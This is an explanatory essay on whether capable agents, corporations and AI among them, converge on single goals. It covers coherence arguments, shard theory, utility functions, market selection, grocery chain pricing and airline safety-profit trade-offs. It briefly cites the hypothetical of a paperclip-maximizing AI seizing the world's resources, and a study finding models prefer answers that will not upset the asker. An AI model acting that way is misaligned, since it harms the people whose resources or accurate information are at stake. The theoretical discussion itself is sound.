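# Corporations and states as test cases for whether capable agents converge on single goals

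## What it would mean for an organization to have a single goal

Corporations and states own property, sign agreements, make plans that run for decades and direct the work of thousands or millions of people. Apart from individual humans, they are the most capable planning agents for which we have long records. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use those records as evidence on whether agents of any kind end up pursuing a single goal once they are capable enough and under enough pressure.

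The question matters for AI because developers train a system rather than writing its aims into it directly, and the aims it acquires may differ from the ones they had in mind. A system that cared about only one thing, without limit, would have a reason to control anything that helped it get more, including resources that people need. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration, a factory AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make them. Such an agent is a single-goal maximizer, which means one can explain all of its choices as ways of getting as much as possible of one thing, such as paperclips, profit or power.

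### The dispute in AI

Some writers expect highly capable AI systems to become maximizers of this kind, or something close to it. Much of their case rests on an argument that Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) sets out for general readers. An agent that chooses inconsistently loses things it values and gets nothing in return, so a competent agent should come to choose consistently. Others doubt that this will happen. In the essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod expects trained AI systems to resemble mammals, none of which behaves as though it were maximizing one fixed quantity. Fear, play and friendship arose in mammals because they helped the animals survive and reproduce, yet mammals value them for their own sake. One commenter replied that present systems may well be muddled, but that people, or the muddled systems themselves,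 could still deliberately build a maximizer.

The most developed account of how learned values might stay plural is shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting, so similar thoughts come up more readily in similar company. Many such episodes leave a person with many shards. Udell's overview *Shard Theory* compares the larger ones to parties in a negotiation. For example, a person who dislikes her own egotism may turn down an offer from a top-ranked law school because she foresees that going there would strengthen it at the expense of her other values. Udell adds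 that if the shards bargained perfectly, the result would resemble the pursuit of one blended objective. So shard theory allows for value unification, the process by which an agent's several aims merge into one goal or one fixed ranking, but it does not predict that one shard will drive out the rest.

### Why both sides cite organizations

Corporations came into the dispute as artificial agents that already exist. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that a corporation fits the textbook definition of an intelligent agent because it has goals, makes plans and uses resources to carry them out. A large corporation is also distinct from even its most powerful member, as when Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers thinks that selection pressure has left a population of corporations bent on gathering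 and protecting wealth, because those that behave this way survive or multiply more than others. The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) goes further in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, calling corporations paperclip maximizers with an overriding command to raise profits and shareholder value. He cites Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the warnings on its opioid OxyContin.

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. Most of the steps still hold. Corporations are goal-directed, their goals differ from humanity's, and they are far more powerful than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the human race. Grace concludes that anyone making the argument must say what makes AI different.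 One reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that she picked the wrong organizations because the US and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company, which is a good reason to look at states as well as firms.

Some people who expect capable agents to be maximizers think the comparison with corporations tells us little either way. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* observes that the people inside a company do not all have the same aims. An executive may pass up a gain for the company for fear of personal legal liability, and companies often plan worse than their own chief executives could. On this view, corporations are not maximizers because they are not very capable agents. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles notes that people who accept the comparison then tend to disagree along political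 lines. Part of the trouble is that "the corporation has a single goal" can mean several things, and historical evidence against one meaning may not count against the others.

### Three claims under one phrase

Someone who says a manufacturing firm has a single goal may mean that it values profit for its own sake and everything else only as a means to profit. Such a firm would install sprinklers only where fires would cost more than the sprinklers.

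A weaker claim is that the firm has many goals but trades them off consistently. It may care about profit, the safety of its workers and the town where it began, and give up the same amount of one for a given amount of another wherever the choice arises. Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one stable set of trade-offs. Those trade-offs can depend on the firm's circumstances. A firm close to bankruptcy may spend less on safety than a rich one, and its choices are still coherent if it would do the same whenever it was equally close to bankruptcy.

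The remaining claim is about effectiveness, which concerns only whether the organization's actions achieve its aims. A company devoted wholly to profit can lose money for years because its managers misread the market. A ministry can run each of its programmes very skilfully while one programme undoes the work of another.

It is hard to tell whether an organization has one goal or several. Kuipers concludes from American court decisions that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify it by long-term value to shareholders. A company that pays for a local clinic will give that justification whether its directors care about the town or only about recruitment. To tell which, one would have to see what the directors did once the clinic no longer benefited shareholders.

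Recent work on language models found that more capable models were more coherent, but it found no sign that they were converging on a single goal. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start work on the one they chose. They measured coherence by counting how often a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The more capable models did this less often and had stronger preferences, but they preferred many different things, including short versions of tedious jobs, well-written questions, and questions whose honest answer would not upset the person asking.

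Whether a model's preferences look coherent depends on the test. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported that larger models' stated preferences were more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. They took outcomes from that study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41.3% of comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better in both conditions. The standard is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, an agent's preferences can look coherent on a fixed list of choices and much less so when the list varies, and this is as true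 of a company's policy documents as of a model's answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a further gap, between preferences and behaviour. For seven models, a single ranking predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, yet the paper reports that the models' behaviour did not follow from the ranking as one would expect of an incentive.

### Utility functions

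The standard tool for describing trade-offs is the utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that the agent prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. Suppose the manufacturing firm acts on this one, with money in millions of dollars:

U = profit + 6 × (accidents avoided)

A firm's utility function, U, might imply that it will give up as much as $6 million of profit to avoid one more accident. Only the relative sizes of the utility values matter, so doubling every value, or adding a thousand to each, would leave the firm's choices the same. A firm that wanted nothing but profit would have the simpler function U = profit.

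When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs the utility of each by how probable it thinks the outcome is and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

EU(action) = Σ (probability of each state of the world) × (utility of the outcome in that state)

A safety programme costs $4 million and has an even chance of avoiding two accidents, and otherwise avoids none. If the firm values each avoided accident at $6 million, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 2 × $6 million = $6 million. The expected net benefit is $2 million, so the firm adopts the programme.

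Utility is only a way of writing down how an agent ranks outcomes, and the formula may have a hundred terms. The phrase "maximizes utility" makes it sound like something the agent wants, as a miser wants gold. This causes a good deal of the confusion between wanting one thing and having stable exchange rates between many things.

Some utility function can also be found to fit any behaviour. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. A utility function fits even these seemingly inconsistent trades perfectly if we say that the agent wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. The claim that an organization maximizes something therefore means very little unless we specify beforehand what it maximizes and over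 what period.

### Wasted resources and the pressure toward coherence

Now suppose that the firm's warehouse division spends $2 million for each accident it avoids, the chemical division spends $20 million, and the accidents are equally bad. If the firm moves $20 million from the chemical division to the warehouses, it will have one more accident in the chemical division and ten fewer in the warehouses. That is nine fewer accidents on the same total budget.

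The firm can keep moving safety money from the chemical division to the warehouses, with smaller gains each time. The cost of avoiding an accident rises in the warehouses as they run out of cheap improvements, and falls in the chemical division because it gives up its least useful measures first. Once the two costs are equal, at perhaps $6 million, further transfers don't help. The firm now behaves as if it valued avoiding an accident at $6 million, even if nobody there ever wrote down such a figure.

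Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three lives, or a liver transplant for $1 million and save one. If no single price per life fits his decisions, he could have saved more people with the same money. In practice the result is approximate, because some purchases are too big for the budget. And if he buys everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, any price in between fits his decisions equally well.

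None of this determines what the firm should value. If its directors think a chemical accident is ten times as bad as a warehouse accident, then spending $20 million to avoid the first and $2 million to avoid the second reflects the same rate, and there is no waste to remove. But the directors can't change the rate from one decision to the next without loss. Suppose that in its budget the firm accepts ten more warehouse accidents to avoid one chemical accident. Later, when it assigns its inspectors, it accepts one more chemical accident to avoid five warehouse accidents. Together, the two decisions leave the number of chemical accidents unchanged and add five warehouse accidents. That is a worse result however one weighs the two kinds of accident, as long as warehouse accidents count for something.

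When an organization trades off its goals at different rates in different decisions, it could do better with the same resources. An owner, auditor or rival may notice, which creates pressure to make the rates consistent. Bales expects similar pressure on AI systems from the work of developers, the commercial survival of more capable systems, and the use of AI to improve AI. But this pressure gives a firm that cares about both safety and profit no reason to stop caring about safety. That would take some further pressure, such as an owner who wants only money or a market where firms that care about anything else don't survive.

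The strength of the push toward consistency is an open question. Grace points out that any such force has finite strength, and that its speed in a given system has to be measured. An agent who notices one inconsistency may also change a single preference and end up with circular preferences as bad as the old ones. Bales adds that comparing every option with every other takes time and computing power that the agent could use to learn about its surroundings. A swindler who cannot exploit someone's inconsistent preferences can also usually lie to him instead.

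The mathematics is also disputed. Coherence theorems are supposed to show that an agent who cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a course that it considers worse than another it could have taken. Advanced agents will avoid such choices, the argument goes, and so will look like maximizers. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that such theorems exist. One point of dispute is whether an agent must be able to compare every pair of options or may have no ranking between some of them. Bales suspects that the argument for full comparability succeeds, but he finds a gap in the assumption that a small enough risk of disaster is always worth taking for some gain. He concludes only that pressure will make capable systems more consistent than they would otherwise be, which may still leave them well short of full consistency. The accident example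 supports about the same conclusion without relying on the disputed theorems.

### How consistent members can form an inconsistent group

An organization has a source of incoherence that a single person does not have, or not in so plain a form. Bales describes a company board of three, Alice, Bob and Carol, who decide by majority vote. Suppose they have money for one project and rank the possibilities like this:

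| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Pay a dividend | Build a factory | Buy a rival |
| Bob | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend |
| Carol | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend | Build a factory |

Each member's ranking is consistent. But by majority vote, the board prefers the factory to the rival (Alice and Bob against Carol), the rival to the dividend (Bob and Carol against Alice), and the dividend to the factory (Carol and Alice against Bob). No utility function over the three projects can describe these circular preferences, because it would have to assign the factory a higher number than the rival, the rival a higher number than the dividend, and the dividend a higher number than the factory.

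The board's circular preferences can cost the company money. Suppose the board has settled on the dividend, and each change of plan costs $1 million in fees. Every member thinks that is worth paying for a project they like better. Bob and Carol vote to buy the rival, then Alice and Bob vote to build the factory, and then Carol and Alice vote to go back to the dividend. The company has spent $3 million and has the plan it started with.

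It also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the board first chooses between the factory and the rival, the factory wins and then loses to the dividend. If it first chooses between the rival and the dividend, the rival wins and then loses to the factory. The board adopts whichever project the chair holds back for the second vote. An outsider who saw only the minutes might conclude that the company wanted a dividend, when the dividend won only because Alice, as chair, held it back for the second vote.

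A three-member board's majority preferences can run in a circle only if no two members share a ranking, since any two who did would win every vote. Still, boards do vote by majority in what Bales calls a ruthless commercial environment, and democracies change priorities when they change governments, even as they compete with other states for wealth and military power. Bales takes this as modest evidence that institutions can be inconsistent and still succeed, either because few people are in a position to exploit the inconsistency or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. Boards and cabinets also bargain, and this bargaining is the starting point for treating the firm as a coalition, a group whose members have different aims and keep renegotiating the terms on which they act together.

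### The questions to ask of each case

Before using an organization as evidence, we need to know who pressed it toward a single goal and how hard. The pressure may come from an owner, a ruler, a creditor, a competitor or an enemy army. The best sign of its strength is what happened to people who resisted. A company that keeps several goals when nobody objects is weak evidence that multiple goals can last. The evidence is much stronger if its managers could lose their jobs for keeping them.

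The organization's ability to plan also matters. Those who expect maximizers are making a prediction about capable agents, so they can fairly set aside an organization that could not foresee the results of its actions or get its orders carried out. This ability varies within a single organization. A state may be able to move an army across a continent but unable to find out what its own factories produce.

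Another question is whether the organization's trade-offs were stable across situations. One way to check is to compare what it gave up for the same thing in different departments or years, as with the $2 million and the $20 million. Mission statements are poor evidence of this. A large difference needs explaining, and the first explanation to rule out is that the two things were not really the same.

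The last and hardest question is whether any remaining disorder came from having several aims or from ignorance and error, since a divided organization and a badly informed one can leave much the same record. AI researchers have met a version of this problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into a part that recurs in the same direction and a part that varies at random from one attempt to the next, and reports that the random part made up a larger share the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Historians cannot run an organization a hundred times, but they can ask whether its departures from the official goal kept benefiting the same people, which suggests a competing aim, or followed no pattern, which suggests error. Even that can mislead, because a whole organization may share one false belief and err in the same direction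 for years.

How people act once they learn the facts is often better evidence. If the chemical division spends $20 million per accident because nobody had ever compared its figures with those of the warehouses, the company should start moving money out of the division once someone does. If the head of the division understands the comparison and still fights to keep his budget, he wants something that the comparison left out.

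## Retail chains: does competition force firms to maximize profit?

The market selection argument gives economists a reason to expect firms to behave as if profit were their only goal, even if their managers have other goals. A firm that gives up profit for something else will have less money to expand than its rivals and will eventually shrink or close, leaving the most profitable firms. Armen Alchian set out a version of this argument in 1950, and Milton Friedman set out a stronger one in 1953.

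The argument assumes little about how managers make decisions. A grocer may set his prices by habit, by guesswork or by copying a nearby shop. He stays in business if those prices happen to be profitable, and otherwise a grocer with better prices replaces him. Friedman concluded that firms behave "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns".

Alchian was more cautious, as Dutta and Radner (1999) point out in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. His survivors are "those who realize positive profits", and he thought a firm needed only to do better than its competitors. A shop that could earn $1 million a year but earns $200,000 still makes a positive profit. The other $800,000 may have gone on higher wages, a shorter working week for the manager or mistakes. The economist Herbert Simon argued similarly in his 1978 Nobel lecture that when competition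 is imperfect, workers and owners can bargain over whatever is left once the firm has enough to survive. But a rival that earns the full $1 million can use some of it to cut prices, which may wipe out the shop's $200,000. So the selection argument depends on how far competition pushes the minimum profit a firm needs to survive toward the maximum it could earn.

### Two models of selection

In Dutta and Radner's model, an entrepreneur runs a firm whose earnings go up and down at random. He decides how much risk to take and how much money to pay out to himself and his investors. The rest stays in the firm as a reserve:

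reserve = starting capital + all earnings so far − all payouts so far

A firm fails when its reserve reaches zero. An entrepreneur who maximizes profit chooses the policy with the highest expected total of discounted payouts. Each extra dollar of capital adds less to earnings than the one before, so beyond a certain reserve a dollar is worth more to the investors than to the firm. His best policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches that level, then pay out everything above it. Because this policy caps the reserve, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it, so the firm is certain to fail. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can build up its reserve without limit, so it has some chance of lasting forever.

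Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and its investors discount future payouts at 5% a year. In the simplest version of the model, where the firm can't grow, investors do best with a reserve ceiling of about $16.8 million. A firm that starts with that reserve lasts about 120 years on average. If it started with the same reserve but paid out a steady $1 million a year, it would have an 88% chance of never failing.

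After enough time, almost all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit, provided that some such firms could raise money at the start. Dutta and Radner show that they can when investors' going rate of return is below what the best firms could pay. But the theorem is about an unlimited future, and 120 years is a long time for a company. A profit-maximizing firm's investors would rather have their money early than own a firm that outlives them, so the firm's failure is not a mistake. Survival and profit are different goals in this model, and firms that hoard their earnings are more likely to survive.

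In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) reach a result closer to Friedman's. In their model, firms have no bad luck, and doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Firms also cannot borrow, so they grow only by reinvesting what they earn. If two owners are equally patient and one consistently earns a higher return by maximizing profit, his firm eventually drives out the other's. But a more patient owner can win the market with a lower return because he reinvests more. For example, an owner who values next year's dollar at 90 cents and earns 10% on his capital has a discounted return of 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99. He will eventually lose the market to an owner who values it at 95 cents and earns only 8%, for a discounted return of 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026.

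Even when only profit maximizers are left, the market may not behave as the standard theory predicts. As one kind of firm grows, it sells more, the price of its product falls, and a different kind of firm becomes more profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, prices and output never settle, and in one the economy produces less than it could. They take this as support for the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who argued that anyone who believes in profit maximization because of selection should build the theory on selection itself.

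Outside investors further weaken the case that competition forces firms to maximize profit. If they all forecast correctly, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, so selection has no such firms to eliminate. If they disagree, those who are wrong can grow richer and keep funding such firms.

The two models differ mainly in how they treat luck. In Dutta and Radner's model, paying investors leaves a firm with less money for bad years. Blume and Easley's model has no bad years, and higher profit simply means faster growth. Neither model shows how much profit a real firm can forgo and still survive. Finding that out requires estimating what a firm could have earned and comparing it with what it did earn.

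### One price for every store

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) studied this question for American retailers in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*. Large grocery chains are a fair test of the selection argument because most have nearby competitors, decades of experience and the ability to plan supplies and promotions for tens of thousands of products. The main data were checkout records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains.

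A single chain's stores serve customers with very different incomes. In the average chain, income per person is about $23,100 among customers of a store near the bottom of the range and $41,600 near the top. Yet most chains charged nearly the same price for a given product in all their stores in a given week, although a few varied prices by region. One chain charged almost the same for orange juice where people earned $13,000 a year as where they earned $50,000. Across the food chains, prices rose by only 0.47% for each extra $10,000 of local income, and at least part of that rise came from averaging prices over a week in the data. When 114 stores changed hands in eight mergers, they switched to the new chain's prices, although their customers had hardly changed.

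Whether this costs a chain money depends on how customers respond to prices. Let e be the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If e is the same at every price, the most profitable price is

price = marginal cost × e / (e − 1)

where marginal cost is what one more unit costs the store. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated e for each product in each store from weekly sales. A store may cut a price because of local demand, which would distort the estimate, so they relied on price changes that the chain made at the same time in other areas. Within a typical chain, e was about 2.81 in stores with very price-sensitive customers and 2.22 in stores with less sensitive ones. The formula gives a price of 1.55 times marginal cost for the first group and 1.82 times for the second, a difference of 17%. The actual difference was 0.4%.

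The chains set their overall price levels much better. Chains with richer customers charged more than chains with poorer ones, by roughly the amount the formula predicts.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could have earned another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the most profitable price in each store. They kept this estimate in the version published in 2019. *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of an earlier draft, puts the loss at 7 to 9% of profit. That percentage is higher because a grocer's profit is only a small part of its revenue.

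The later version reports losses as a share of revenue instead of profit because calculating a share of profit requires an estimate of each store's fixed costs, such as rent. Under one set of assumptions about those costs, the newer estimates come to 11.7% of profit for the median chain, but the percentage is very sensitive to the assumptions. If a chain kept only 3 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, a loss of 1.6 cents would be more than half of that profit.

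### Was it a mistake?

A chain can charge the best price in each store only if it knows how customers there respond to prices. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, estimated demand for 2,000 brands. They found that customers respond to prices much more similarly in stores of the same chain than in stores of different chains, and that a retailer could not easily distinguish demand in its different stores with the data it had. This explains why a chain would not set a separate price for each product in each town. It explains less convincingly why a chain would not use a simpler scheme that moves all the prices in a store up or down together according to local income, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow expect would also bring large gains.

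An experiment casts more serious doubt on the size of the loss. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, worked with a Midwestern grocery chain that tried 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 stores. On average, sales fell by only 0.34% for each 1% rise in price. Ordinary data from the chain's other stores implied a fall of about 2%, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow's correction for local demand did not eliminate the difference. One possible reason is that stores tend to cut prices when customers are most responsive, which makes price cuts look more effective than they are.

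If an elasticity of 0.34 captured customers' full response to price, no price would maximize profit, because the chain could always earn more by charging more. A 10% price rise would bring in about 6% more revenue from fewer sales. So either the chain was pricing too low overall, a much more basic failure to maximize profit than charging the same everywhere, or high prices drive customers away over a longer period than the three months Bray and colleagues allowed for. Either way, the $16 million is a rough figure, although the uniform prices are not in doubt.

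Uniform prices can also be the more profitable choice when chains compete. *An Empirical Study of National vs. Local Pricing by Chain Stores* (Li, Gordon and Netzer, 2018) examines American sales of digital cameras from 2007 to 2010. Two electronics chains charged the same price across the country, while a discount chain set its prices locally. If an electronics chain priced store by store, it would cut prices wherever it had a rival nearby, the rival would cut its own, and both would earn less. A chain committed to a national price can't join a local price war. It charges too little in towns where it has no rival, but if it has rivals in most places, it gains more than it loses.

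In simulations, the two electronics chains earned 5.3 to 8.4% more profit when both set national prices than when both set local ones. The discount chain faced no competitor in many towns and would have lost 8.7% of its profit by switching to a national price. So none of the three could have done better by changing its policy alone. When one of the electronics chains left the business, the other's gain from national pricing almost disappeared.

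This probably does not explain the grocery prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that food chains with more competitors nearby did not price more uniformly than the rest. Li and colleagues also assume that a chain can commit to a national price, for example by posting it online, but most of the grocery chains did not post the prices of individual products.

### Rules of thumb or rival aims?

One of the two main explanations that people in the industry gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow for uniform prices was that customers would feel cheated if they found the same product cheaper at another branch. A chain that keeps its prices uniform for this reason is still trying to make money. The British supermarket Asda told regulators that giving up its national prices would be "commercial suicide".

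The other explanation, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect matters more, was inertia. According to one consultant, when computer systems made more sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, chains used them to improve price levels and the pattern of sales but didn't change how prices differed between stores.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March studied one department of a large department store and wrote its simple pricing rules as a computer program. For ordinary goods, the rule was to divide the cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 sold for $9.95. The program matched the store's price to the cent for 188 of 197 ordinary items, or 95%. It also got 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns right.

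These results show how the department set its prices, but not that it wanted something other than profit. Dividing the cost by 0.6 gives a price of 1.67 times cost. The formula for the best price gives the same answer when e is 2.5, which is in the middle of the range that DellaVigna and Gentzkow found in food stores. A buyer who cared only about profit but couldn't measure demand for each item might well settle on such a rule. He would charge too much for some goods and too little for others, and he might never find out which.

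Simon called this kind of decision satisficing. People search until they find an option that meets their aspiration level, the result they treat as good enough. He also noticed how a broad goal breaks up into narrower ones. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, he watched two officials argue over money for the city's playgrounds. One wanted to spend more on upkeep and the other on play supervision, although they seemed to agree on the programme's purpose. Nobody could measure what another dollar would achieve in either use, so each official judged by the part of the work he knew.

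Managers in a retail chain also have narrow goals, such as a budget for markdowns or a target for regional profit. A former executive told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that such a manager would respond to a better pricing method with "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science". The manager's targets began as ways to make the chain profitable, but he sticks to them even when they reduce profit. This is partly an agency problem, a gap between what owners want and what the people acting for them do when the owners can't fully watch them. The teams that would have to do the extra work of local pricing would get little of the extra money.

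Even so, the retail evidence looks mostly like chains pursuing profit by rules of thumb. If they had been giving up profit for some other goal, someone should have benefited, and it is hard to find anyone who did except the managers, who were spared some work. The poor did not benefit, since DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that customers of stores in the poorest areas paid about 3.4% more than they would have if each store had charged its most profitable prices, while those in the richest areas paid about 6.5% less.

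Chains that stood to gain more from local pricing also varied their prices more, as one would expect if the main obstacle was the cost of setting up a new system. According to NBER's summary, drugstores and general discount chains seem to have doubled the flexibility of their pricing between 2006–08 and 2012–14. Firms would do this if they were slowly learning how to make more money, but not if they valued uniform prices for their own sake.

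The chains could keep this habit despite competition partly because their rivals had it too. On Alchian's view, a grocer only has to keep up with other grocers, and few of them were doing any better. A chain that can survive a habit that costs $16 million could probably also survive spending $16 million on a second goal, such as higher wages, but nothing in the grocery prices suggests that the chains had such a goal.

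## Airlines: safety and profit as goals pursued in turn

A firm that prices its goods by rule of thumb may still have profit as its only goal. Richard Cyert and James March, who reproduced a department store's prices with a computer program, doubted that the people within most firms agree on even that goal. Their 1963 book founded the behavioral theory of the firm, which explains a company's decisions by how its managers set targets, notice problems and bargain with one another.

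Airlines are a good test of the theory. Safety and profit conflict, at least in the short run, because replacing a suspect aircraft costs money. Failure at either can put an airline out of business. The records are also unusually good. Even privately held US airlines have to disclose their financial results, and the National Transportation Safety Board logs every accident.

### The firm as a coalition

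March argued in a 1962 paper, "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", that paying people is not enough to make them all pursue the owner's goal. A paid mechanic still wants enough time to inspect an engine, while a scheduler wants the aircraft back in the air, and no contract can list every decision on which they will disagree. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, recounts March's comparison of the executive to a "political broker", who cannot end such conflicts by paying everyone and having them agree on one higher goal. Cyert and March went further: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not".

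The executive can still offer side payments, which are whatever members of the coalition get for going along. These include money, authority and better treatment, but many are promises about policy. For example, an airline's chief executive who needs the pilots to accept a tighter schedule might win them over by promising that no manager will question a captain who delays a flight for safety. Unlike a bonus, which only divides money the airline already has, this promise changes how the airline will fly and so how much it will earn. It then works as one of the airline's goals, and an executive who breaks it may lose the pilots' cooperation.

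Cyert and March thought bargains of this kind were central to how a firm gets its goals. The review *Organizational Goals* lists the five goals they had in mind: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. They also had the impression that most managers spend more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

Gibbons contrasts this with the work of Herbert Simon, March's co-author on an earlier book. Simon wanted to know how people with limited knowledge manage to act sensibly together, while March asked why sensible people act less sensibly once they are in an organization. Simon's approach suits a firm that pursues one aim badly, and March's suits a firm with several competing aims. Gibbons thinks we need both but finds March's more useful for real organizations.

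The two problems are also linked, because disagreement among a company's members can leave it badly informed. Cyert and March expected departments to slant the information they pass on to get the decisions they want, and expected the people who receive it to discount it.

### How firms contain conflict without settling it

A coalition would never act if it had to settle every disagreement first. Cyert and March described several ways firms act without doing so. The review *Content and process* (2023) sets these out together with later evidence.

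One way to handle conflicting goals is to let each department decide its own part of the problem. An airline's maintenance department worries about faults and its sales department about ticket revenue, and neither has to weigh faults against revenue. At Motorola, the managers of an established business saw a new technology as a threat, while headquarters saw it as an opportunity. The company eventually separated the two units, which let each concentrate on its own technology.

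Firms also satisfice, Simon's term for accepting a good enough result instead of seeking the best one, and this makes agreement easier. An airline usually cannot both maximize profit and minimize accidents. But it may have dozens of ways to earn $50 million with no more than 20 serious incidents, and its departments can accept any of them.

When managers can't satisfy all their goals at once, they may attend to them one at a time, which is called sequential attention. A company that misses its profit target works on profit until it reaches the target, then turns to the next goal it is falling short of. Its managers never have to argue over or calculate how much profit to give up to prevent an accident, though their decisions may be worse as a result.

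Finally, a firm may have organizational slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep its members contributing. These may be spare aircraft, generous staffing or an unchecked travel budget. Economists often treat slack as waste, but it also reduces conflict, because two departments that want different things can both have them. Slack accumulates in good years and serves as an emergency reserve in bad ones, though Cyert and March did not think that managers build it up deliberately.

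In this theory, a firm usually changes because it has missed a target. Managers then look for a remedy close to the symptom and stop at the first one that seems adequate. Cyert and March called this problemistic search. If maintenance costs have risen, managers look for savings in maintenance, even if a better route network would save more.

### Four years at an airline

The targets themselves move. In Cyert and March's formula, next year's aspiration level is a weighted average of three numbers:

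next target = a × current target + b × current result + c × average result of similar firms

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. A firm with a large a is slow to change its expectations, and one with a large c mostly follows its rivals.

An example airline sets each new target by giving a weight of 0.5 to its previous target, 0.3 to its own result and 0.2 to the result of similar airlines. In its first year it aims for a profit of $50 million and earns $60 million, while similar airlines earn $55 million. Its next target is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 55 = $54 million. It uses the same formula to set a limit on serious incidents, and similar airlines have 20 of these every year. Similar airlines earn $35 million in the second year and $45 million in the third.

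| Year | Profit target ($ million) | Profit ($ million) | Incident limit | Incidents | Goal that managers work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 18 | Neither |
| 2 | 54 | 30 | 19.4 | 19 | Profit |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 19.4 | 26 | Safety |
| 4 | 43.7 | 23 | 21.5 | 19 | Profit |

In the first year the airline could have earned $80 million, but it spent $20 million of that on extra spare aircraft for the engineers and new offices for the sales staff, none of which it needed. Both departments were content, and nobody had to ask which mattered more.

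Then fuel costs rise by $50 million. The airline cuts the extras, so its profit falls by only $30 million, but profit is still far below its target. With no slack left, managers save another $14 million a year by cutting routine maintenance. In the third year profit reaches $44 million. That would have been a failure in the first year, but the target has fallen to $43 million, so managers stop worrying about profit. Meanwhile, incidents have risen from 19 to 26. Managers turn to safety and hurriedly hire mechanics for $21 million a year, which brings incidents back to 19 and pushes profit below its target again.

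The airline accepted seven more incidents to save $14 million, or $2 million per incident. It then spent $21 million to reduce incidents by seven, or $3 million each. No single value for an incident justifies both decisions, and the airline ended up with as many incidents as in the second year and $7 million less profit. If managers did not foresee the effect of the maintenance cut, this was partly an error. Otherwise, their trade-offs changed with whichever target they had just missed.

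If fuel costs had risen by only $20 million, cutting the extras would have covered the increase. An observer would have seen the airline meet both targets and might have concluded that its goals did not conflict.

### What airlines do after an accident

In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD found that airlines in financial trouble do not put safety off until their profits recover, at least for one kind of decision. This is the opposite of what sequential attention seems to imply. They combined the accident records of airlines around the world with a database of passenger aircraft to study whether airlines changed their fleets after a hull loss, an accident that leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing a suspect model with a more reliable one is expensive, because the airline usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium.

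INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than the more profitable ones.

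Gaba and Greve argue that managers who miss several targets at once begin to fear for the company, so they give priority to the goal that matters more for its survival. A profitable airline can survive the scandal of another crash, but a financially weak one may not.

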